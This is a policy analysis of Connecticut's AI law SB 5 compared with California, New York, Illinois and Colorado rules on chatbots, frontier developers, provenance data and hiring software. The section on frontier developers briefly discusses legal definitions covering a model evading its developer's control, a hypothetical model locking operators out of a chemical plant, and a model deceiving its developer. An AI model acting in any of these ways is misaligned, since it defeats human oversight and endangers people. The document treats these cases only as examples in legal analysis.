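In California, an injured family could sue under SB 243 itself for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. This makes a large difference in practice, because a family can pursue its own case, while an attorney general's office has to choose among many. California will also publish data from operators' yearly reports, which cover how often companions send users to crisis lines. Connecticut's attorney general will have to get that information by other means.

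California has since gone further. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed another chatbot bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its backers named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and obliges operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Connecticut's protocol would refer a minor to a crisis line without telling the parents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the California bill, so at least one large operator thinks it can work under stricter rules than Connecticut's.

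### Frontier developers

Section 2 of the Act regulates how frontier developers treat employees who raise concerns. Connecticut does not require these developers to adopt safety frameworks, undergo audits or report incidents to the state. Ropes & Gray describes section 2 as "a safety regime", but the section does not regulate how developers build or test models.

A frontier developer is anyone doing business in Connecticut who trains, or intends to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the last calendar year. California and New York use the same thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster, so the three states are regulating largely the same few companies.

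Section 2 protects reports about catastrophic risks, so the definition of that term determines how much protection employees get. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute, either by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

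The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from combining a model with other software if the model did not materially add to the danger. It also depends on the term "frontier model", which section 2 never defines but which presumably means a general-purpose model above the computing threshold.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) also count incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. Morrison Foerster notes that Connecticut omits this. If a model running a chemical plant locked out its operators and caused an explosion that killed 60 people, the loss of control would be enough to meet California's definition. In Connecticut, someone would have to show that the model had committed a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes.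 That may be possible, because section 2 defines a cyberattack as exceeding authorised access to a system and impairing it, which is roughly what locking out the operators involves. This would narrow the gap between the laws, but Connecticut's definition would still exclude a disaster in which the model used only the access it had.

The rules on catastrophic risk protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address certain serious dangers. These include model theft that leads to death or damage, deaths caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test. A researcher who tests models for weapons knowledge would qualify, but a salesperson who came across her results would not. Other rules would still protect the salesperson if he reported suspected illegal conduct to the authorities.

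Section 2 forbids any "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that lets the company punish these employees for their reports, which is narrower than a ban on retaliation itself. If a manager dismissed the researcher with no policy behind the decision, the company could argue that it had not broken section 2. Connecticut's older whistleblower law would help if she had reported suspected illegal conduct to the authorities. But a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal, and a researcher who had warned only her managers might have no protection under either law. The summary by Ropes & Gray, that developers "may not retaliate", omits this limit.

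Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by 1 January 2027. If the researcher used it to report that a model gave expert help with a nerve agent, the company would have to send her updates on any investigation and on its response. It would also have to share the report at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accused of wrongdoing. The company would not have to tell anyone outside it about the report, and section 2 does not require it to fix the model.

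The section has applied since 1 October 2026, except for the reporting channel. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, which is little for a company with revenues above $500 million. Court orders are a more serious threat, because section 2 does not allow a court to suspend them while the company appeals.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers as SB 5 does. It also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster finds no whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act comparable to Connecticut's.

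Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the Morrison Foerster alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028.

Connecticut's nearest equivalent is the pilot programme in section 33, under which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification organisations. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure the result. The department then sets the scope and minimum standards in an agreement with each organisation. The programme takes effect in July 2027 and ends in June 2030. Because participation is voluntary for developers, one that expects to fail can stay out, which an audit requirement would not allow.

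The gap may be smaller in practice than in law, because a developer large enough for section 2 will usually also do business in California, and people in Connecticut can read the framework it publishes there. But Connecticut's attorney general could not use SB 5 to punish a developer for ignoring its own framework or hiding an incident.

### AI-made media

Section 15 requires the makers of popular image, audio and video generators to attach provenance data to what their systems produce. It has applied since 1 October 2026 to systems that the public can use for personal purposes and that have more than a million users a month. It does not cover AI-written text.

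If someone uses one of these generators to make a picture of a flooded street, the file must carry data that lets a consumer assess whether the system made it. The same applies if the person uploads a real photograph and has the system add the flood, but not if the person only brightens or crops the photograph. The maker must also use reasonable methods to make the data hard to remove, and section 15 mentions the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Both duties apply only as far as is commercially and technically reasonable.

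Section 15 places the duty on the maker of the generator. It does not require a visible mark on the picture, and the person who posts the picture does not have to label it. The social media platform does not have to keep the data or show it to anyone. A viewer may therefore learn nothing from the data unless she suspects the picture and has software that reads the data.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, addresses part of this problem. Morrison Foerster describes the two laws as broadly alike, with the same definition of a covered provider, but only California requires providers to offer the public a free detection tool. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) lists amendments to SB 942 among the bills that Newsom signed that October. Section 18 of Connecticut's SB 5 creates a working group that must propose legislation requiring social media platforms to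 signal when they display AI-made content.

Section 15 exempts sales and licences between businesses, certain video game and interactive services, and tools that only enlarge, compress or clean up a file. Providers do not have to reveal trade secrets or put information about identifiable people in the data. Only the attorney general can enforce the section, again under the unfair trade practices law.

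### Subscriptions, platforms and state bodies

Section 1 requires anyone who sells AI to Connecticut consumers by subscription to give them written notice of the key terms and get their written acceptance before charging them. A chatbot company that may move heavy users to a weaker model would have to disclose this in advance. The section covers any product that "uses or incorporates" AI, which seems to include a film-streaming service with AI recommendations. It also applies to renewals, so read literally, it would require a customer with a monthly plan to accept again every month. It has been in force since 1 October 2026, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

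Section 39 starts on 1 January 2028 and covers platforms that recommend users' posts as a significant part of their service. Before showing a personalised feed, a platform must generally use reasonable methods to establish that the user is an adult, or get a parent's consent if the user is a minor. If the age check is inconclusive, the platform can treat the user as an adult for this purpose. By default, minors can see a personalised feed for at most an hour a day and get no notifications about it between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. When they first open the platform each day, a mental health warning fills three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds. Unlike the other consumer sections, section 39 doesn't limit enforcement to the attorney general or rule out private lawsuits, so parents may be able to sue under the general trade practices law.

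Under section 3, the economic development commissioner has until 1 January 2028 to recommend legislation for the regulatory sandbox, so no company can use it until the legislature acts again. The section 18 working group has a deadline of 1 February 2027 and must also propose rules for general-purpose AI models. From December 2026, the state's public inventory of AI in its agencies must list each system's known risks, where the data allow.

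### Duties to disclose and duties to act

A duty to act requires a company to change a product, a policy or its own conduct. This category is broader than a risk mandate, because some duties to act don't require a company to look for harm first. Provenance data could go in either the disclosure or the action column, since a provider has to change its system to attach it. The table lists provenance data under disclosure because its purpose is to inform people, and lists protection against tampering under action.

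| Part of the Act | Duties to disclose | Duties to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions (section 1) | Limits on use; power to reduce or withdraw features | Get written acceptance before charging |
| Frontier developers (section 2) | Employees' rights; updates to the person who reported; reports to directors | Have no policy that permits retaliation; run an anonymous channel |
| AI companions (sections 4–6) | Notice that the companion is AI; published protocol | Detect risk and refer users; prevent harmful output and claims to be human; protect minors; provide parental tools |
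| Employment notices (sections 7–12) | Notices to workers and applicants; information from developers | None |
| Employment discrimination (sections 13–14) | None | No new duty; the existing ban applies and software is no defence |
| AI-made media (section 15) | Provenance data | Make the data hard to remove |
| Layoffs (section 26) | Whether job cuts relate to AI or other technological change | None |
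| Verification pilot (section 33) | None for developers that stay out | None for developers that stay out; the state must run the pilot |
| State agencies' use of AI (sections 37–38) | Public inventory; published impact assessments | Complete the assessments; follow state standards |
| Platforms and minors (section 39) | Mental health warnings; yearly usage figures | Check ages; get parental consent; apply default limits |
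| Education, studies and planning (sections 3, 16–25, 27–32 and 34–36) | Reports to the legislature; publicity for the AI academy | State bodies set up courses, studies and plans; no duties for private AI companies |

Seven parts of the Act create new duties for private companies. Only the employment notices and the layoff rule consist entirely of disclosure, though the rules on subscriptions and AI-made media are almost entirely disclosure too. "Disclosure-centred" is therefore a fair description of SB 5's rules for employers, but not of its rules for chatbots and social media, which mostly require companies to change their products. The companion protocol counts as a risk mandate, since operators must look for signs of danger and respond to them. Connecticut's legislators were willing to impose such duties on private companies in 2026, particularly to protect children, but they did not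 extend them to software that ranks job applicants.

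## The main views: a retreat, a workable law or a needless burden

Much of the argument over SB 5 is about what it leaves out. Employers must tell workers about software that scores them but do not have to test it. Unions and privacy advocates want employers to check the software for bias and answer for it in court, and by that standard the Act is a retreat. The officials who wrote it call it a balanced first step. Trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, see it as a needless burden and want one national rule instead.

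Many of these groups gave their views at a hearing on 4 March 2026, when the bill still gave rejected applicants the right to an explanation, to correct their data and to appeal. The testimony in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) is therefore about a stronger bill than the one that passed. Unions thought even that version was too weak, and trade groups attacked some provisions that the Senate later removed.

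### Why critics see a retreat

Suppose a hospital's ranking program marks down older nurses. A 58-year-old applicant receives a notice that names the program and the data it uses, then a rejection some weeks later. She cannot tell from either document whether her age counted against her, because the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of applicants. The hospital could make that comparison, but the Act does not require it to.

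Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, supported the notices but also asked for an impact assessment before any employer used such a tool, meaningful human review of every AI decision, and a right for workers to sue. Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, also argued that violations would be hard to correct without private lawsuits. The teachers' union AFT wanted employers to send each notice to the worker's union too. This would have eased the nurse's problem somewhat, since a union that hears from many applicants can spot a pattern that one applicant cannot.

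Employers' groups objected to testing and to lawsuits. NECTA, which represents cable and telecommunications companies in New England, said that anti-bias testing had no clear standards. The clause it criticized only told courts to consider evidence of testing. The objection would matter more if testing were mandatory, because an employer cannot know whether it has passed a test that nobody has defined. On lawsuits, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) argues that a private right of action in one state could freeze a whole category of AI tools, even nationwide, if insurers refused to cover the risk.

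The Act's defenders can also point out that the nurse may still file a discrimination complaint and that a court can order the hospital to produce its data. These options help only if she already suspects discrimination. The notice helps a little, because without it she might never learn that a program had scored her.

The final text gave the unions very little of what they had asked for. Employers' groups got more of what they wanted, but not all of it.

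| Request at the March hearing | Who made it | Did the Act adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Let workers sue | Connecticut AFL-CIO, AFT, Connecticut Voices for Children and others | No |
| Impact assessment before use | Connecticut AFL-CIO | Only for state agencies |
| Human review of every AI decision | Connecticut AFL-CIO | No |
| Copy of each notice to the worker's union | AFT | No |
| No notice after a decision | American Staffing Association | Yes |
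| No mention of opt-out rights in the notice | American Staffing Association | Yes |
| Time to fix violations | NECTA | At the attorney general's discretion, for violations up to the end of 2027 |
| Exemptions for small businesses | CBIA | No |

Colorado made a similar choice in May 2026, when it replaced its main risk mandates with notices and some individual rights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements" and that people still cannot take companies to court under the law. EPIC was not writing about Connecticut, but its objections apply with more force to SB 5, because Colorado at least still lets people correct wrong data after an unfavourable decision and, in some cases, have a human reconsider it.

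The word "retreat" fits Colorado better, though, because Colorado repealed duties it had enacted. Connecticut's risk mandates for private employers never became law, so no worker there lost a right when SB 5 passed.

### The stricter bill that Connecticut did not pass

SB 435, a much stricter bill from the Labor and Public Employees Committee in the same session, combined notices with nearly everything the unions had requested. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), as the bill was titled, would have required the hospital to hire an independent auditor before it used the ranking program and again every year. The auditor would have compared error rates between groups, checked for disparate impact and looked for less discriminatory alternatives. The hospital would have had to file the report with the labour commissioner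 and publish a summary. If the audit found "any disparate impact", the hospital would have had to stop using the program until the commissioner approved a remedy.

Under SB 435, a trained person who could overrule the program would also have had to review every decision. A recruiter could not have read the top 40 applications and rejected the other 360 because of their rank. A rejected nurse would have been given reasons, and she could have seen and corrected the data and appealed to a human. She or her union could have sued, and she could have recovered her full damages from either the hospital or the developer. The bill also covered scheduling and productivity monitoring, which SB 5 excludes.

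Supporters thought the bill also needed work. *Testimony of Diego Flores Romero and Karley Nadolski* (2026), given on behalf of a Yale Law School clinic that represents the Connecticut AFL-CIO, backed the bill and suggested ways to strengthen its enforcement and transparency provisions.

The business association CBIA argued in *Workplace Technology Mandate Raises Employer Concerns* that the bill's definition was so broad that it covered résumé screening, skills assessments and even automated email responses. This criticism is fair, because the audit duty applied to any computational process "used in the course of making" a decision, however little the process affected the result. CBIA also warned of significant compliance costs. Human review would probably have been the largest of these for an employer that uses software instead of staff to screen 400 applications.

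The bill had drafting problems too. It required the first audit "not later than one year prior to" deployment, which literally means that employers would have had to wait a year after the audit to use the tool. The drafters presumably meant that the audit should be less than a year old. The commissioner had until January 2027 to define "disparate impact", three months after employers would have had to stop using tools that caused it. One section reserved enforcement to the attorney general, while the next let workers sue. A court could have reconciled the two by limiting the first section to trade practice claims, but employers would have had good reason to complain.

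The state also probably could not have run the system. The labour department had already told legislators that it lacked the resources for an AI workforce research hub proposed in SB 5. SB 435 would have required the same department to approve auditors, receive audit reports from employers across the state and judge the employers' remedies.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote Tally Sheet* (2026) records that the committee approved the bill 9 to 4, a party-line vote, according to CBIA. The bill reached the Senate calendar on 20 April, and FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026) lists no later action. The Senate passed SB 5 on 21 April.

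### Why its authors call it workable

Senator James Maroney, the main author of SB 5, defended it in the Senate. "Sometimes these machines get things wrong," he said, according to CT Mirror (2026), and he described the bill as "putting in important protections". In his signing statement, Governor Lamont called it "a good balance" between protecting children, treating workers fairly and promoting innovation.

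The best argument for this view is that a stronger law could not have passed. CT Mirror reported that the 2025 bill had collapsed after a veto threat from Lamont. According to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*, Maroney said the governor's office had asked legislators in 2026 to remove the "high-level statement" of reasons that employers would have given rejected applicants. If Maroney had insisted on keeping it, he might have lost the chatbot rules and the whistleblower protections as well.

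A critic could answer that a statement of reasons is a small thing to ask of an employer, and that Lamont also had something to lose from a veto. It would have blocked his own proposals on social media and a regulatory sandbox, which were in the same bill. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how far he would have gone to block the requirement for a statement.

Supporters also point out that members of both parties voted for the bill. In the House, the Republican David Rutigliano said "This isn't overbearing", and several of his colleagues said the bill had dealt with their worries about small businesses. This support is good evidence that the law was politically workable, but weaker evidence of agreement about hiring software, because much of the debate was about children. Joe Hoxha, a Republican from Bristol, said the matter was "way too important for the youth of this country" to wait.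 Bill Buckbee, another Republican, said the effort to protect children online felt "more like theater".

The sponsors' narrower approach also has a practical advantage. Maroney's earlier bills covered high-risk decisions in fields such as employment, health care and housing, while SB 5 regulates particular uses. An employer can more easily tell whether it uses software to choose whom to hire than whether one of its systems is "high-risk". Rock Vitale, whose company Easie helps businesses adopt AI, told the committee that the focus on employment was a "smart, focused approach". But SB 5 offers nothing comparable to tenants or patients whom an algorithm turns down. Pluribus News reported that Maroney had put some housing protections into a 2025 update of the state's privacy law.

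In employment, the sponsors rely on notices to inform workers and on existing discrimination law to punish biased decisions. This approach makes sense if workers can discover discrimination, but the unions dispute that they can.

Two of the three officials who wrote the law have described it as unfinished. Maroney told Pluribus News that "It is a start, it's not an end point" and that he would like to do more work. Attorney General William Tong called it "an important first step". In those statements, neither promised mandatory testing or a new duty to give reasons, and Lamont did not call for further AI legislation in his signing statement. If the governor's office continues to object to requiring reasons, the next bill will run into the same obstacle.

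### Why trade groups call it a burden

CCIA (2026) told the committee that SB 5 would create "an unworkable regulatory framework". Much of its March testimony criticized vague wording. It argued that the definition of an AI companion could cover customer service chatbots, that the bill did not explain what marking synthetic content meant, and that developers could not know what "immediately take action to eliminate such danger" required.

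The Senate addressed much of this. It dropped the duty to eliminate dangers and replaced the duty to mark synthetic content with a requirement that the makers of popular generators attach provenance data. The Act also exempts chatbots that serve only customer service or productivity purposes. After the House vote, CCIA said the measure was still too broad and would affect customer service chat functions and productivity software. That complaint is now convincing only for products that also serve other purposes.

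Another of CCIA's objections still applies after the rewrite. To detect signs of suicide risk, a chatbot has to examine what its users write, and CCIA warned that companies might respond by monitoring users continuously and keeping their data longer. The Act does not specify how an operator should balance detection against privacy.

In a letter asking Lamont to veto the bill, NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, argued that the employment sections "largely duplicate" existing law. The letter cites Tong's advisory memorandum of February 2026, which explained how existing state law applied to AI. The memorandum is awkward for the sponsors because they also rely mainly on discrimination law. But discrimination law does not require a hospital to tell a nurse that a program will score her application, so SB 5's notice requirement is new. The letter also lists data correction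 and opt-out rights among SB 5's duplicated duties, although the Senate had already removed both from the employment sections.

Under SB 5, using a tool "shall not be a defense" to discrimination. NetChoice expects lawyers to read this as making careful testing worthless, which would lead employers to abandon tested software and return to human screening, which has its own record of bias. That reading is probably wrong, because the same sections allow courts to consider evidence of testing, but employers could still act on it.

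The trade groups object mainly to the number of different state laws. CCIA described the laws as inconsistent and potentially conflicting, and NetChoice claimed that many "directly conflict with one another". In a direct conflict, a company would have to break one law to obey another. The NetChoice letter gives no example of this, though it lists laws with different definitions and duties. Those differences cost companies money, particularly small firms without a legal department, but a company can often manage them by following the strictest rule everywhere. NetChoice's first example is Connecticut's threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier developers, but California and New York use the same threshold.

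CCIA also argued that detailed rules become outdated. It said that a law requiring two-factor authentication might have blocked passkeys, a newer replacement for passwords. This is a reasonable warning about rules that prescribe a technology, but it applies less to the employment notices, which an employer can give about any kind of tool.

Both groups asked for a veto in May. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) quotes CCIA's warning in its 7 May request that "SB 5 risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". The same sentence had appeared as a heading in the March testimony. NetChoice advised Connecticut to wait until the shape of the federal framework was clear. Maroney told Pluribus News that the bill was mainly about transparency and did not make Connecticut more of a federal target than it already was as "a blue state".

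### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Only $39 billion of this is lower spending, and the other $561 billion is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster economic growth.

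Six months earlier, he had put the total at no more than $269 billion. The two versions use the same method with different inputs.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption because of preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on $1.3 trillion of federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
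| Federal revenue as a share of GDP | 17% | 17.3% |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The contract saving comes from multiplying 15 per cent by 20 per cent to get a productivity gain of 3 per cent, then applying that to $1.3 trillion of professional services. This works only if preemption leads 20 more workers in every 100 to use AI. If preemption instead raised the number of users by a fifth, say from 40 to 48 in every 100, the gain would be 1.2 per cent and the saving about $16 billion. Wagener offers no evidence for the 20 per cent.

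The tax revenue depends on a larger assumption, a Penn Wharton forecast that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, or about $659 billion that year. Wagener assumes the gain grows gradually from 2026, adds up the ten years and counts 17.3 per cent of the total as tax revenue.

But the forecast was for the effect of AI, and Wagener credits that whole effect to preemption. His table adds the entire gain to a baseline forecast of GDP and labels the result GDP with preemption. This would be correct only if, with state laws in force, AI added nothing to the baseline for ten years. His text claims only that without preemption, adoption would probably slow and "most" of the benefits would arrive after 2035. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be $56 billion.

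Wagener calls his figures conservative because they use Penn Wharton's forecast, the lowest of the four he considered. That forecast is cautious about how much AI will add to the economy, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on removing state laws. He gives plausible reasons why differing state rules might slow adoption, including delayed product launches and higher insurance premiums, but measures none of them. He also leaves out the value of any harm that state laws prevent.

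Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure is based on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate. CCIA also has an interest in the result because, according to CFO Dive, it lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

Even if the estimate were perfect, it would not show what SB 5 costs. Wagener published it six months before SB 5 became law, and it covers every state's AI laws together, including the two or three new ones he thinks each state could pass every year. He counted one AI law enacted in Connecticut in 2025. His method does not distinguish between a notice on a hospital's application page and a ban on some kinds of AI model, though the two would have very different effects on growth.

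### Where the views part

How much of a retreat SB 5 represents depends on what other laws require in practice. It looks weak beside Colorado's 2024 duties and weaker still beside SB 435, but Colorado has since dropped most of those duties, and SB 435 never reached a vote in the full Senate. A stricter law in force elsewhere would be better evidence that Connecticut could have required more of employers.

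The sponsors' case also depends on disclosure changing what employers do. An employer embarrassed to describe a dubious tool to applicants might drop it or test it first. CCIA doubts that people pay attention to repeated notices. It was discussing hourly chatbot reminders, which it compared to the cookie notices that people dismiss without reading, but applicants could also ignore a paragraph on a job application page. If they do, the unions will want to add duties and the trade groups will want to remove the notices.

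The remaining dispute is over who should set the rules. CCIA and NetChoice want Congress to set one standard that displaces state laws. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, has focused on attempts to override state laws without Congress. He wrote that the U.S. president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", in an article quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can preempt state law, so the argument there is about whether it should, and whether a national rule should let states such as Connecticut require more.

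## What Colorado required in 2024 and what it requires now

The duties that make SB 5 look like a retreat come mainly from Colorado. In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to put broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI, according to the National Law Review. Two years later, before anyone had enforced the law, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The two laws differ so much that how SB 5 compares with Colorado depends on which one is used.

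### The 2024 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions included those on jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. A factor was substantial if it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. Connecticut's early drafts of SB 5 used the same loose test. A Denver hospital that used an AI program to rank applicants for nursing jobs would have been a deployer of a high-risk system, and the firm that sold the program would have been its developer.

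Both would have owed applicants reasonable care to protect them from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The 2024 Act defined such discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "unlawful" tied the duty to discrimination that other laws already banned. The Act newly required companies to look for that discrimination before anyone complained.

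The 2024 Act also set out what care involved. The hospital would have needed a risk-management programme, with people and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination. At least once a year, and within 90 days of any major change to the AI program, it would have had to write an impact assessment covering the program's purpose, data, outputs and performance, the risk of discrimination, and what the hospital had done about that risk. It would also have had to review the program separately each year to check that it was not discriminating. If the hospital found discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. A developer that learned of such a problem would have had the same deadline to tell the attorney general and its other customers.

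The hospital would also have had to tell applicants, before the decision, that it used a high-risk system, explain the system's purpose and describe it in plain language. A rejected nurse would have received the principal reasons, including how far the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data. She could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible.

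These duties were less strict than their reputation suggests, and much lighter than those Connecticut's SB 435 would have imposed. The hospital would have written its own impact assessment, with no outside auditor, and would not have had to publish it. A company that followed the prescribed steps was presumed to have used reasonable care, and one that found and fixed its own violation had a defence if it also followed a recognised risk framework. Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the programme and the assessments under certain conditions. Only the attorney general could sue.

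### Why nobody enforced it

Polis wrote to legislators that he was signing the law with reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators delayed it to 30 June 2026 but left it largely intact, according to Werner (2024, later updated) in *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*.

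By March 2026 the Colorado AI Policy Work Group had drafted a full replacement for the 2024 law, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). Polis signed the final version on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the 2024 law was due to take effect. CBS News described the bill's support as broad and bipartisan in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

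The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the 2024 text, but the repeal does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The only exceptions to that date are a few other provisions, such as the orders to write rules. On a literal reading, the 2024 duties may therefore have come into force on 30 June 2026 and may last until the end of the year. The state's Department of Law still treats some of the 2024 text as in force, since it cites a power from the 2024 Act as one basis for its new rules.

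The gap has probably mattered very little in practice. Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act, and after a federal lawsuit against it, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not do so that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, described the Act as "never implemented", which is safer wording than "never took effect".

### What the 2026 Act requires

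The 2026 Act drops the word "high-risk" and covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, whether or not it involves AI. SB 5's definition is almost the same. The Connecticut Senate switched from "process" to "technology" in April, a month after the Colorado working group's draft, so Connecticut's drafters may have borrowed the idea from Colorado.

The law covers a tool if it "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The law applies to the same fields as in 2024, except legal services. Hospitals and other health-care bodies are exempt from most of the duties when they treat patients but not when they hire, so the Denver hospital's ranking program is still covered. Small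 employers are not exempt, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that nonprofits are covered too.

Littler reads the 2026 Act as excluding independent contractors and anyone who lives outside Colorado. The text supports excluding contractors, because it covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. Excluding nonresidents is doubtful, because the definition of a consumer includes anyone whom a company doing business in Colorado is evaluating for an opportunity there. That seems to include a nurse in Wyoming who applies to the Denver hospital.

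The developer must give the hospital a description of the tool's intended and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations and risks, and instructions for using and monitoring it. If the developer knows that the tool gives older nurses lower scores, it would probably have to disclose this, but it no longer has a duty to find out whether the tool does so.

Before the hospital uses the program, it must tell applicants that it will do so and how they can learn more. A prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the hospital must describe the decision and the program's part in it in plain language, explain her rights, and give her a simple way to request more information. On request, she can get the program's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used,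 as far as the developer has supplied this information.

She can also ask to correct factual errors in her data, such as a nursing licence wrongly recorded as expired, but not her score, because the right excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

Her strongest right is to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the program, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not simply default to the program's output. But the hospital owes her this only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 390 of 400 applicants are rejected and 200 ask for a review, the hospital will surely argue that reviewing all 200 is not commercially reasonable.

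Developers and deployers must each keep records for three years to show that they complied. Davis Polk notes that the 2026 Act does not impose a duty of care or require a risk-management programme or impact assessment. The Act also does not require them to report discrimination to the attorney general.

### Who pays when a tool discriminates

Unlike the 2024 Act, the 2026 Act confirms that both the developer and the deployer can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide the fault between them according to what each did.

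The law also stops the vendor and the hospital from contracting out of this liability. For example, it voids a clause that makes the hospital pay for any discrimination claim, including one caused by the vendor's own bad design. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of this change. The ban does not protect a hospital that used the program in a way the vendor never intended, if the vendor supplied the required documents. Either company may still buy insurance.

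This gives a vendor a financial reason to test its product, although no provision requires testing. The strength of that reason depends on how often people win such cases, and applicants who never see the overall pattern of scores will rarely bring them.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before he sues. He doesn't have to if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature assumed the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time and gave his department $46,190 for the first year, which is very little for a law that covers hiring, lending, housing and health care statewide.

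### The attorney general's rules

Much of what the 2026 Act means in practice depends on rules that Weiser had to adopt by 1 January 2027. His department published a draft on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. He adopted the rules on 19 November, according to the recruitment newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). As of 3 December they were not yet final. Staney also reports that a court order in xAI's challenge to the law has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

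The 2026 Act does not make its start depend on Weiser finishing the rules in time, although Davis Polk says it does. If the rules were late, employers would still have duties under the Act but less guidance on how to meet them.

Colorado's adopted rules largely settle a question that SB 5 leaves open: whether a program's score influenced a decision when the recruiter read every application in full but saw the score printed at the top. Under the rules, as Staney quotes them, Colorado will presume that it did whenever the employer reviewed a score, ranking or recommendation before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter independently studied other substantial information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else can't meet that standard. Evidence that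 the employer has gone against the program's advice also helps to rebut the presumption.

The presumption applies only to whether the tool is covered, not to whether anyone discriminated, but it gives the hospital a reason to record how its recruiters use the scores. In Connecticut, the attorney general would have to show that the score "meaningfully" altered the outcome, using records that SB 5 does not require the hospital to keep.

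Business groups wanted the presumption narrowed. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that several parts of the October draft went beyond the statute. This argument is fairly weak when applied to the presumption, because the 2026 Act expressly lets the attorney general adopt presumptions about material influence.

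His complaint about timing is stronger. Businesses had already asked for more time to comply, but in its cover letter to the October draft, the department offered only a statement that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". As Crenshaw points out, that statement does not bind the attorney general later. So the Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

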